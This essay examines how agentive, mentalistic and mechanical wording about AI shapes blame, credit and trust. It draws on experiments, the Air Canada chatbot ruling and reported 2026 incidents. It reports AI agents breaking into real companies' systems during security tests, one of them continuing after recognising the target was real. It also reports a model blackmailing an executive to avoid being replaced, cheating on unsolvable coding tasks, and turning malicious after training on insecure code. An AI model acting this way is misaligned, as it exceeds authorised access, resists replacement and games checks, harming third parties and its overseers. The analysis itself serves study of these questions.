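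The choice of agent can affect blame even when readers know what happened. Petersen and Almor describe an experiment by Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky about a Mrs Smith who reaches for a napkin in a restaurant. Some people read that she "toppled the candle" and ignited the tablecloth, while others read that "the candle toppled" and the tablecloth ignited. Both groups could work out that she had knocked it over, but the first group blamed her more and thought she should pay more. Other researchers later replicated the result.

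### Credit for a portrait, blame for a cure

When a report says that an AI did something, several people may be responsible. In 2018 the auction house Christie's sold a computer-generated portrait, *Edmond de Belamy*, for $432,500 after estimating it at $10,000. Christie's told the public that an artificial intelligence had created it. A Paris collective called Obvious had selected, printed and marketed the picture, and it received all the money, although it had apparently used code that a 19-year-old programmer, Robbie Barrat, had put online.

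The sale prompted Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, to test how describing such a system affects who gets the credit. They randomly assigned people to read about either an AI that an artist used as a tool or an AI artist that acted for itself. The reported statistics imply at least 320 participants. Those who read about the AI artist held the AI more responsible for the work and the human artist less. But they also held the technologist who had created the learning algorithm more responsible. When dividing $400,000 in prize money or fines among the people involved, they likewise gave a smaller share to the artist and a larger share to the technologist.

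The agent wording shifted responsibility away from people in some roles and towards people in others, including the maker of the system. But the AI also acted more independently in one of the two descriptions, and Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which difference mattered.

Petersen and Almor wrote two versions of a story with the same events. A chatbot called "Dr. A.I." recommended a dangerous home cure for a cold, which put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the other, the recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I.", and the company had a larger part in the preceding sentences. The researchers kept answers from 122 students, who rated the responsibility of the AI, the company and the patients from 1 to 100.

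Petersen and Almor conclude that wording that made the AI the agent led all readers to hold the company less responsible. The average ratings don't show this. The company scored 72.1 with the agent wording and 69.3 without it, a small difference in the opposite direction, and the AI scored about 49 or 50 either way. The researchers put little weight on averages because many ratings were bunched at 0, 50 or 100. They relied instead on a statistical model that let the effect of the wording vary with a reader's experience of AI. In that model, inexperienced readers held the AI more responsible when the story made it the agent, and experienced readers did not.

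The result for the company is harder to interpret. The model has one coefficient for the wording and another for how the wording's effect changes with experience, and the two have opposite signs. The effect would therefore weaken or reverse as experience grew, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that everyone blamed the company less. Both versions of the story also ended with the families preparing to sue the company, which strongly hinted at whom to blame. The study gives some reason to think that wording affects how inexperienced readers see the AI, but little reason to think that it protects companies.

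The ratings also cast doubt on an assumption behind the fear of shielding, that blaming a machine reduces the blame given to others. On average, participants gave the company 71, the AI 49 and the patients 42, which adds up to well over 100. People can blame a machine and its maker fully for the same harm. Damages, unlike blame, are a fixed sum that someone has to pay, and a chatbot has no money.

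*Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, a later experiment with 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore, varied the facts instead of the words. Participants mostly gave people more credit for good results from a language model when it had been trained on those people's own earlier work. This training generally made no significant difference to the blame people received for harmful results. An experiment on credit, such as the one about the portrait, may therefore be a poor guide to blame.

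### The airline's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada after a grandmother's death. The chatbot on the airline's website suggested customers could claim its reduced bereavement fare after booking. Employees later told Moffatt this was wrong, and Moffatt claimed the $880 difference in fare, according to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada's 'remarkable' denial of liability*.

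A tribunal in British Columbia decided the case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in February 2024. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument remarkable. The "separate legal entity" wording is the tribunal's, though people often quote it as the airline's. The lawyer Barry Sookman (2024) reproduces the passage, in which the tribunal begins its summary of the argument with "In effect".

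The tribunal answered that the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website", and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. Mondaq reports that the tribunal found Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers should not have to check one part of a website against another. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

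The tribunal described the chatbot in mechanical terms, but a human-like description should have led to the same result. In law, an agent is someone who acts on another's behalf, and a company is generally responsible for what its agents tell customers in the course of their work. If an airport clerk had given Moffatt the same advice, Air Canada could not have avoided liability by arguing that the clerk had a mind. It would have had to show that the chatbot was independent of the airline, which is a much stronger claim than saying that the chatbot gave the advice. The tribunal did not have to decide whether the chatbot understood the airline's fare policy.

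### How the companies described the break-ins

The break-ins of 2026 raised the same question about systems that did far more than answer customers. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, reported the first on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the intrusion as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". An AI agent here is a program that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision. The disclosure names no company behind the agents, but this was hardly evasive, since OpenAI did not connect its own agents with the break-in until 20 July.

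OpenAI (2026) announced the connection the next day and gave a longer account on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On the same day METR, which evaluates AI systems, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed separate cases in which their models entered other organisations' systems during tests by the security firm Irregular. Anthropic described its cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Meta issued a statement, quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), and Google confirmed its cases to journalists, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*.

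| Who, and when in 2026 | What they wrote that the AI did | How they explained it | What they accepted or announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 21 July | A combination of its models "drove" the incident | The models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test | Stricter controls and stronger protections |
| Anthropic, 30 July | Claude models gained unauthorised access | Claude believed that real systems were part of the exercise | It would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone" |
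| Meta, 5 August | The model "exploited a security vulnerability" | A misconfiguration by Irregular gave it internet access | An investigation |
| OpenAI, 26 August | Its models took "dangerous actions that no human directed" | Training may have reinforced cheating, and safeguards were missing | The incident "should never have occurred", and staff should have acted on early signs |
| METR, 26 August | "OpenAI agents coordinated" the attack | They seemed to want to understand how the test was scored | Nothing, since it was an outside investigator |
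| Google, 18 September | Gemini entered three companies' systems, then stopped | It believed that the sites were part of the test | It had made sure that the companies knew |

In the headline of OpenAI's first notice, OpenAI and Hugging Face "partner to address" a security incident. This wording suggested that the incident had come from elsewhere, though the text below made clear that it had not. The August account described OpenAI's own part much more frankly.

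A sentence can also make a mistake its agent. In Meta's explanation, "a misconfiguration by Irregular" gave the model internet access, and the only organisation connected to the error is Irregular, not Meta. Anthropic's wording later moved in this direction. In July it attributed the internet access to a misunderstanding "between us and our evaluation partner". Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, attributes it to a misconfiguration "inside a third-party evaluation environment". The later sentence is a short summary, but it leaves out Anthropic's share of the misunderstanding. The July offer to act "as if" the responsibility were Anthropic's alone concerned the repairs, and left open how much of the blame Anthropic thought it deserved.

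In these cases, mental words often made the machine seem less to blame, although critics usually fear that such words will make it seem guilty. A Fortune (2026) article on the OpenAI case said that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". Anthropic explained most of what Claude did by a false belief, much as we might excuse an actor who smashes a real window because he thinks it is part of the set. The excuse also helps the developer, who needs a better test if the model was mistaken but has to train the model differently if its aims were bad. Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of *alignment*, the match between a model's aims and its makers' intentions. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google likewise denied that Gemini had acted against its training.

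The excuse that a model believed everything was simulated can be checked. Anthropic reported that one of its three models, Opus 4.7, continued its attack after recognising that the system was real, so that false belief can't explain everything the model did. METR's claim about motive can also be checked against evidence. METR wrote that the attack seemed "primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer rather than stealing answer keys", whereas OpenAI had said in July that the models broke in to obtain test solutions. METR based its claim on more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 records of their actions and written reasoning. METR was right to write "seemed", because the written reasoning may not match the process behind it, as with Claude's account of its addition.

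METR wrote mostly about the agents because it had set out to study their behaviour. Its scope excluded how OpenAI investigated the incident and what the company planned to change. METR also disclosed that OpenAI could remove non-public information and had commented on a draft, and that METR had changed the structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR stood by its conclusions, but anyone studying the wording of such reports should know that the company they concern may have influenced it.

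### What the press wrote

Journalists did not consistently hold one party responsible either. Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, wrote that the models "broke out" of their testing environment. That phrase fits the OpenAI case, in which the models found a way through the barriers, but Anthropic had said that its models used an open path and did not deliberately try to escape. A public radio report on Meta's case, carried by WUWM (2026), made this distinction and attributed the model's internet access to human error. Taylor Kerns (2026) made Gemini the agent in the headline, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, and blamed human error in the line beneath it.

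News reports sometimes shifted their focus from the AI to its developer as the facts came in. In July, Axios published *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). In August, it published *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which reported that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" those signs. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) mentioned both the company and the model, writing that OpenAI "accidentally exploited Hugging Face" when one of its models broke out. These are only examples, and nobody has counted how often reporters used each kind of wording.

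### Does agent wording shield companies?

*Rethinking personhood and agency* (2026) warns that people who say "the system decided" may excuse a harmful result or follow a machine's recommendation without examining it. A doctor who accepts a doubtful diagnosis from a program can come to feel that the decision was never hers. Similarly, when a company's report describes something "no human directed", readers may infer that nobody is responsible because nobody told the AI to do it. That doesn't follow, since we hold a dog's owner responsible for a bite she didn't command. In the sentence where OpenAI uses the phrase, it says the danger arises "without proper safeguards", and providing those was OpenAI's job.

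A report that names only companies, however, can hide behaviour that nobody asked for. "Anthropic's faulty test led to three break-ins" is accurate and puts the blame on an organisation that can accept it, but it leaves out how differently Anthropic's three models behaved once there were signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 carried on, Mythos 5 reasoned its way back to the conclusion that it was in a simulation, and an unreleased research model stopped. Anthropic warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. Even so, a regulator who read only about the faulty test would conclude that closing off internet access had solved the problem, and would have no reason to ask why one model stopped and another didn't.

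The Decoder reports that METR wants outside researchers to investigate how an agent's reasoning developed, whether the agent tried to deceive people, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. Investigating the training leads back to decisions that people made. Describing what a model did can therefore be a step towards holding its developer responsible, provided that the description also covers those decisions.

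### Whom a senator questioned

A letter from the US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) suggests that agent wording does not protect companies from officials' questions in practice. Writing to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on 7 August, she said that the models of several companies had "independently planned and executed an attack" and described a pattern of "malicious behavior", which is stronger agent wording than any of the companies used. She still asked Meta who could authorise tests with reduced safeguards, whether its staff had followed its own rules, and when it had told the victim.

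She still addressed her questions to Meta, even though the testing firm had been named. She called misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and asked Meta to explain how Irregular's test environment had worked. She also asked Meta about the model's "apparent objectives" and whether the company had questioned the model about its behaviour.

A single letter can't show what she would have asked if the companies had worded their statements differently. She was also arguing for federal rules on AI testing, and a frightening description of the models strengthens the case for regulating their makers. For a politician with that aim, describing the AI as an agent increases the pressure on a company.

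Her letter mentions OpenAI and Anthropic as well as Meta, but not Google, although Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google had known since the end of July and felt it did not need to tell the public. It confirmed the break-ins only in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported them, so the senator had no public account to ask about in August.

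## Can purely mechanical wording mislead too?

Critics of words like "understands" usually recommend plainer ones, such as "computes" or "matches patterns", and treat these as safe. Many scientists who studied animals followed similar advice for most of the twentieth century, and some of them came to think it caused its own mistakes.

### What happened in animal research

In the 1890s the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan had a fox terrier called Tony, who could open the garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched him learn this by pushing his head between the railings again and again until one day he happened to lift the latch. A visitor who saw only the finished trick might have thought that Tony understood latches. In 1894 Morgan proposed the rule now known as *Morgan's canon*, that we should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental ability if a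 lower one would explain it. He later added that the rule allows the higher explanation when there is independent evidence that the animal has the ability.

Some of his successors applied the rule more strictly than he did. The Dutch primatologist Frans de Waal complained that scientists would call the laughter of a tickled ape "vocalized panting". The phrase describes the sound correctly, but a reader who knew nothing else might think the ape was out of breath. De Waal called the refusal to see human-like traits in animals *anthropodenial*. He argued mainly that apes and people share recent ancestors, so when both behave alike in similar situations, the simplest guess is that the causes are alike too.

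That argument doesn't extend to chatbots, which have no ancestors in common with us. Their training on human writing is another reason to expect some resemblance, but a weaker one, because very different machinery can produce the same text. Animal research also shows that an animal can fail a test because the test doesn't suit it, and that lesson does apply to chatbots. Elephants once seemed unable to use tools because they would not pick up a stick to reach food. But an elephant smells with its trunk, and holding a stick gets in the way. In 2011 Preston Foerder and colleagues reported that an elephant called Kandula, given a large plastic cube, rolled it under some fruit and stood on it to reach the food.

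The American philosopher Cameron Buckner pointed out another source of error in 2013. Researchers often compare animals with an inflated picture of human thought, as if people always reasoned carefully and never guessed. He called this *anthropofabulation*. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) applies the idea to tests of grammar, where researchers may demand near-perfect answers from a network but overlook the mistakes that people make. The same criticism can be made of the work on potemkin understanding, in which people never took the whole test.

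### When a model fails a test

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply these lessons to language models. They distinguish *performance*, how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success, from *competence*, its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and a nervous student may be competent but perform badly. Researchers readily suspect language models of being like the cheating student. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers rarely consider whether the models are like the nervous one, and call this *auxiliary oversight*.

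Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested whether models prefer "Every child has studied" to "Every child have studied", both by asking a model which sentence is better and by comparing the probabilities it gives to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often gave better results, presumably because answering a question about grammar requires more than following grammar. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about tests of whether a model can keep track of another person's false belief. A model that hasn't been trained to answer questions may fail to follow the required format but still give the right ending a higher probability than the wrong one.

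People sometimes get more help than the language models they are compared with. In one comparison, people did better than models at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences with several clauses nested inside each other. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Andrew Lampinen gave the models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting.

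A dispute about letter puzzles is harder to settle. In these puzzles, if ABC becomes ABD, then MNO should become MNP. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that models solved them at least as well as the average person. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet. If the new alphabet begins A, X, C, M, B, Q, for example, and AXC becomes AXM, then CMB should become CMQ. The models did worse, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's team answered that the shuffled puzzles require counting along the alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool for running code. People also have to keep their place in the alphabet, but they can look back at the printed letters.

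Too little computation can also hide an ability. Jonas Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model that can repeat its internal calculation as often as the user allows. One test sentence described someone who put glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big, and after more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". Anyone who stopped it early would have concluded that it could not solve the problem.

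An ingenious defender could explain away any failure this way. Millière and Rathkopf therefore require that the extra demand actually lowers performance and that it is separate from the ability being tested. The letter puzzles show that the second condition can be hard to judge, because finding the next letter in a strange alphabet might be part of reasoning by analogy. The distinction between ability and performance also matters more to a scientist than to a user, since a patient with a wrong diagnosis is no better off if the chatbot could have found the right one under ideal conditions.

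### Different methods of doing the same thing

A second mistake, which Millière and Rathkopf call *mechanistic chauvinism*, is to assume that a machine lacks an ability because its method differs from ours, however well that method works. In their view, a model that has learned a general way to add really can add, even if no person has ever added that way.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes such a method, which Sheridan Feucht and colleagues found in Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B. When someone asks which month comes eight months after June, the model turns June into 6, adds 8 and turns 14 back into February, rather than moving eight places round a circle of twelve months. It uses the same 28 units for sums about weekdays, hours and plain numbers. To add, it combines several circles, much as the small network did when it added on a clock.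 Hardly anyone works out dates like this, but the method covers a wide range of cases, which is a better reason to credit the model with an ability than any resemblance to us.

One can fairly object that human thought must be the standard, because people are the only clear example of thinking in language and the models learned from human text. Millière and Rathkopf accept human thought as the place to start looking, but reject it as a condition a machine has to meet. If the definition of adding included the use of nerve cells, no computer could add, and we wouldn't need an experiment to show it.

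### "It only predicts the next word"

Saying that a chatbot "only predicts the next word" is probably the most common mechanical description of one, and it is partly true. Language models produce text one piece at a time, and developers first train them to predict text. But the word "only" adds a claim about how the model arrives at each piece, which neither fact supports. A chess program outputs one move at a time whether it finds the move in a book of openings or compares millions of positions.

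A model that produces one word at a time can still look ahead. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was about to write the second line of a rhyming couplet, Lindsey and colleagues found that features for possible rhymes, such as "rabbit", were already active. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with a different rhyme. "Predict" also becomes less accurate as training continues. Developers later reward whole answers that people prefer or that pass a computer's check, so the final probabilities are no longer estimates of how any existing text continues.

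Without the "only", the description can be very informative. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood ought not to matter. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks and found this effect. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51 per cent of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence, but 13 per cent when it was an unlikely string of words. It reversed a list of words correctly 97 per cent of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53 per cent when it was not.

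The same reasoning explains errors that would be baffling if a person made them. Asked to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, GPT-4 correctly answered 622.4. Asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6, but the right answer is 490.2. The first formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so it appears all over the internet, whereas the second has no particular use. Someone who thought of GPT-4 as a person who knows arithmetic would have expected it to get both right.

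These models are old, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current chatbots make such mistakes. In 2024 the same group tested o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. It did much better than its predecessors but was still more accurate when the answer was a likely one.

McCoy and colleagues compare language models with Clark's nutcracker, a bird that hides thousands of seeds and has to find them months later. Biologists could therefore expect the bird to have a good memory for places, and experiments confirmed that it does. But nobody would conclude that its brain "only stores seeds" and contains no memory. Similarly, knowing what a model had to do in training suggests where it will succeed and fail, but doesn't settle what it learned in order to succeed.

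### "It only matches patterns, like a lock"

"Pattern-matching" excludes almost nothing. The lock matches a pattern of cuts, the porter matches a face to one he remembers, and a mathematician matches a pattern when she notices that a new problem resembles an old one. A phrase that broad can't show that a phone is more like the lock than like the porter. The phrase could have the narrower meaning of comparing the input with a stored template, but then it would be false of the network that learned to add on a clock.

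The plain words are partly metaphorical too. "Predict" normally describes a person saying what will happen. Freire and colleagues point out that replacing a human metaphor with a mechanical one brings in new assumptions. A lock does nothing until someone puts in a key, has very few possible states, and responds only in ways its maker chose. None of this is true of the AI agents that broke into companies in 2026. A manager who thought of such an agent as a complicated lock would have little reason to ask what it might do with an open internet connection.

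Mechanical words may also change how people think of themselves. *LLMorphism* (2026) suggests that people are starting to use terms such as "next-token prediction", "training data" and "hallucination" to describe human memory and creativity. People have compared the mind with the latest machinery before, including hydraulic systems and later computers. Someone who reasons that chatbots write like people and only complete patterns may conclude that people only complete patterns too.

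There is little evidence of how much any of this misleads the public. Inie's and Hou's teams found hardly any difference between the effects of human-like and plainer wording, so their results don't support fears about mechanical wording any more than they support recommending it.

### Queloz's argument about trust

Queloz and Beckmann object to purely mechanical wording for a different reason. They argue that it doesn't help us decide whether to trust a model's answer. They imagine a doctor who asks a chatbot about a puzzling patient and has to decide whether to trust its unusual diagnosis. Knowing that the model multiplies numbers or matches patterns doesn't help her, because it does so whether its diagnosis is brilliant or ridiculous.

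She needs to know which patterns it matches. The model may track how the disease's causes, symptoms and treatments depend on one another, or it may only produce words that often occur together in medical text. If she dislikes the word "understands", she can call the first kind "structure-tracking pattern-matching" and trust the answers it produces. But she has then drawn the usual distinction between understanding and parroting, and used it as usual to decide which answers to trust. Queloz and Beckmann call this the *reintroduction argument*. A mechanical vocabulary either fails to separate the answers that deserve trust from those that don't, or brings back the idea of understanding under another name.

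Test results alone are not enough for the doctor to rely on instead. Two models can both score 95 per cent on an exam when only one of them depends on shortcuts, and they may give very different answers about a patient unlike any in the exam. Looking up how the model did on similar patients doesn't solve the problem, because which patients count as similar depends on what is wrong with this one, and that is what she is trying to find out. So she has to ask about the process that produced the answer, including whether the diagnosis would change if a cause of the disease were different, and whether it fits with the model's answers about treatment. Philosophers have used the answers to questions like these to define understanding.

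Lindsey and colleagues did this on a small scale. They described to Claude 3.5 Haiku a woman thirty weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under the ribs on her right side, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested disturbed vision, a symptom of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that the description never mentioned. Inside the model, the symptoms in the description activated features for pre-eclampsia, which activated features for its other symptoms. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fits its second candidate, a disorder of the bile ducts. For this question, at least, the model did more than link words in the description directly to words in the answer. But it may not work the same way for another patient, and the method reconstructs the model's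 calculation only approximately.

### Could a new word do the job?

The argument works against anyone who treats all pattern-matching as alike, but it may not require the word "understanding". Engineers already say that a network "generalises" or "relies on a shortcut", and these phrases were enough to explain why one classifier identified horses by a photographer's tag. Daniel Koshland improved the rigid lock-and-key model by adding induced fit, a mechanical idea that distinguished molecules that only bind from those that also react. Airlines decide how far to trust an engine without asking whether it understands flight, though engines face a much narrower range of new situations than a doctor's chatbot.

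Queloz and Beckmann would answer that a critic who draws such distinctions, and trusts the machine accordingly, has effectively conceded the debate. This goes too far, because on Queloz's own bow-tie account, "understanding" also leads people to infer consciousness and responsibility. Many critics would be satisfied with a technical word that kept the link with trust and dropped the others. Queloz and Beckmann supply such a term, *sound circuitry*, which means inner mechanisms that mirror the relevant relations in a subject closely enough that the model would answer reliably if those mechanisms controlled its output. The definition doesn't mention consciousness or responsibility, so a critic could adopt it.

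*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that new words are necessary anyway, because machines group things in ways that people don't. People can learn some of these unfamiliar concepts. Researchers have extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters. But grandmasters are unusually good students with a strong reason to learn. A doctor told that a model has sound circuitry for pre-eclampsia will probably ask what that means, and the shortest useful answer is that the model understands the disease in some respects.

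A new word also gives less guidance than the old one. "Understands" suggests what to test next, such as whether the model can explain its diagnosis or handle an unusual case. With people, passing one of these tests is good evidence that they will pass the others. Queloz and Beckmann warn that the old word becomes dangerous when we make the same inference about machines. They compare a language model with a jury whose members are replaced every morning and inherit only the notes on the table. Some jurors are experts and others go by a witness's manner, but the jury returns one verdict. A good verdict therefore doesn't show that the same expertise will decide the next case.

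### Do human terms predict what a model will do?

If the intentional stance is right, thinking of a chatbot as having aims and feelings should help people predict what it will do. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), three researchers at Anthropic, defend a version of this claim in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that a network trained to predict human writing learns to imitate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They think it may be a mistake to ascribe beliefs and aims to the network, but sensible to ascribe them to the character, as readers do with people in a novel.

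Their best evidence concerns what models learn from bad examples. When Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to slip security flaws into computer code, it also began to express a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. Saying that the model matches patterns gives no obvious reason to expect this. Marks and colleagues argue that a malicious person might secretly write dangerous code, so the training makes the Assistant more like a malicious person. The same idea explains why the effect disappeared when the training examples explicitly requested insecure code, although the code was unchanged. Writing bad code on request is no sign of malice, just as a child who plays a bully in a school play isn't learning to bully.

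This explanation is persuasive, but it came after the results. Edward Turner and colleagues report that experts surveyed before Betley's team published had not expected those results. The experts already had the same human concepts, so the concepts were evidently easier to apply afterwards. The explanation is also compatible with the mechanical description, since human terms should fit the Assistant because the network learned to predict text by and about humans.

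Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) goes further and says there may be risks in failing to reason about models in human terms. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, and found the pattern of inner activity typical of each. They then put an early version of the model in charge of a fictional company's email. The emails showed that the company was about to replace the model and that the executive responsible was having an affair. The model blackmailed him in 22 per cent of trials. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern raised that rate, and strengthening the "calm" pattern lowered it.

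The "desperate" pattern also made the model cheat more often on programming tasks that it could not solve honestly, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed calm. In those cases, measuring the pattern could have revealed a danger that was not apparent from the model's tone. Anthropic does not claim that the model feels desperate.

Once the researchers had measured these effects, they could have called the "desperate" pattern "number 112" and predicted cheating equally well. The word "desperate" gave them a reason to look for the pattern and a guess about what it would do. Such guesses are useful only to the extent that we can make them before seeing the results. Strengthening "anger" moderately led to more blackmail, but strengthening it a great deal led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. An angry person might do that, but might also send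 more threats, so the result would have been hard to predict from the word "anger" alone.

*Whether, Not Which* (2026) offers a closer comparison of methods. It used descriptions of emotional situations written with clinical expertise and without emotional keywords. It reports that these revealed a distinction inside models between registering that a text is emotional and identifying the emotion, and that standard methods of language research had missed this distinction. This suggests that psychology can be a useful source of tests, though the study didn't compare two ways of predicting behaviour.

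Marks and colleagues also list cases that seem to count against their theory. Models with advanced mathematical skills have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed in its private reasoning, answered no, then apologised and said it was true after all. Marks and colleagues attribute these errors to the network portraying the character badly, just as a novelist who is wrong about the boiling point of water might make a clever chemist wrong too. They may be right, but if we attribute every human-like act to the character and every strange one to the network, no behaviour could count against the theory.

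They do make a more definite claim, that the Assistant's intentions will be human-like even when its skills are not. This would fit the evidence from ciphers and arithmetic, where a human picture of skill gave people the wrong expectations. It would also fit the findings of Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024). *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* draws on about 19,000 examples of how people judge where a model will succeed after seeing what it got right or wrong elsewhere. Their judgements followed a consistent pattern, but it did not match the models' performance well. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them.

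Human terms don't always work for aims either. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), people and language models chose their own goals while learning. Each model's choices differed more from those of the person most like it than one person's choices usually differed from another's. None of these studies directly compared human and mechanical descriptions by asking one group of people to predict a model's behaviour from a human description and another group to predict the same behaviour from a mechanical one.

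## Which ways of describing AI systems mislead less?

Describing a machine in human words can attribute too much to it, but mechanical words can leave out what its users need to know. Researchers and philosophers have proposed several other ways of writing about AI, which we can compare using the sentence "The chatbot understood the patient's question."

Suppose a patient asks the chatbot on her clinic's website, "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" It replies that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and advises her to ask a pharmacist. Before putting the chatbot online, the clinic tested it on 200 questions about drug combinations, and 188 of its replies were relevant. Someone who reads only the sentence describing its reply to the patient might infer that the chatbot handles such questions reliably, that it is conscious of her worry, or that it is itself responsible for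 the advice. The facts support only the first inference.

### Labels without meaning

The oldest proposal is to use a name that suggests nothing. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, attacked researchers who used the name UNDERSTAND for a program's main loop, the part that runs over and over. Such a researcher, he wrote, is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question". McDermott suggested that the researcher call the loop G0034 instead and see whether he can convince anyone that it does some part of understanding. *wishful mnemonics* (2023) describes how the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell later revived the complaint by including the use of such names in a list of common fallacies about AI.

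The habit came from ordinary programming. In a passage quoted in *Danger of suggestive terminology*, McDermott thought it helpful there to name the parts of a program after their purposes. Anyone can check whether a routine called SORT puts a list in order, but there is no such simple check for a routine called UNDERSTAND.

*Truly Part of You* gives one of McDermott's examples, in which programs stored knowledge as named points joined by named links, such as an IS-A link from HAPPINESS to STATE-OF-MIND. His test was to replace a name with a meaningless symbol and see whether the programmer still admired the system. If STATE-OF-MIND becomes G1073, the program records only that happiness is a G1073. All its apparent knowledge about minds came from the programmer's knowledge of English.

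A language model passes this test more easily, because the numbers inside it start without English names. Researchers who label its features "known entity" or "desperate" can follow McDermott's advice by naming a feature only after they have changed it and seen what happens. The words "until proven innocent" imply that evidence can justify the name given to part of a program.

The advice is much less useful to a newspaper reader, who can't do the testing. If she reads that the chatbot ran process G0034 on the patient's question, she has no reason to trust or distrust the reply.

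### Who used it, and for what

Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, recommend describing what people use a system to do. They advise against words for thinking and feeling, including words for mental failures such as "ignore", because only something that could pay attention can ignore anything. They also advise against phrases that make the system the one who acts, as in "ChatGPT helps the students", or a partner, as in "co-write". Finally, they advise against words such as "told" and "lied", which imply that the system meant to communicate.

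A longer paper by Inie, Bender and P. Zukerman sorts the expressions into eight categories. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026) on "De-anthropomorphizing 'AI'"*, lists many of the replacements that paper suggests. "Speech recognition" becomes "automatic transcription", "image recognition" becomes "image labeling", and "ChatGPT assisted students" becomes "the students used ChatGPT".

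"Automatic transcription" is a clear improvement because it describes the system's output and omits nothing the reader needs. "The students used ChatGPT" makes clear that the students were the ones acting, but it omits the claim that ChatGPT helped them, which may have been the point of the original sentence. "Image labeling" suits a program that sorts photographs but not a phone that unlocks by face, because the phone doesn't label anything. "Face matching" would be better for the phone.

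Bender and Inie also prefer to say what a model is "good for" rather than "good at", because "good at" suggests a skill. But to find out whether a chatbot is good for answering patients, a clinic has to check how often it answers them well, so changing the preposition doesn't remove the question of ability.

The suggested replacements also don't always name people, despite the advice to do so. Glessmer replaces "the model consumes data" with "data is used in setting model weights", which removes the eating metaphor but still doesn't mention the company that collected the data. Naming the user can also be impossible. Nobody used OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face, so a sentence about who used them, and for what, would leave out the break-in.

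The word "output" is not neutral about understanding, either. It suits Bender and Inie's view that a chatbot does not actually answer questions. For someone who thinks a model partly understands what people ask, the word hides a real difference between a relevant reply and a string of random words. Even "tool" has connotations. Glessmer, who works in university teaching, has decided to say "AI products" instead of "AI tools" because companies sell them for profit.

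Bender and Inie admit that rephrasing takes effort and may feel awkward at first, but they expect people to get used to it, as people do with other changes in language. They also point out that companies design chatbots to seem like conversation partners, so a reporter who writes "output" is working against that impression.

### A character who understands

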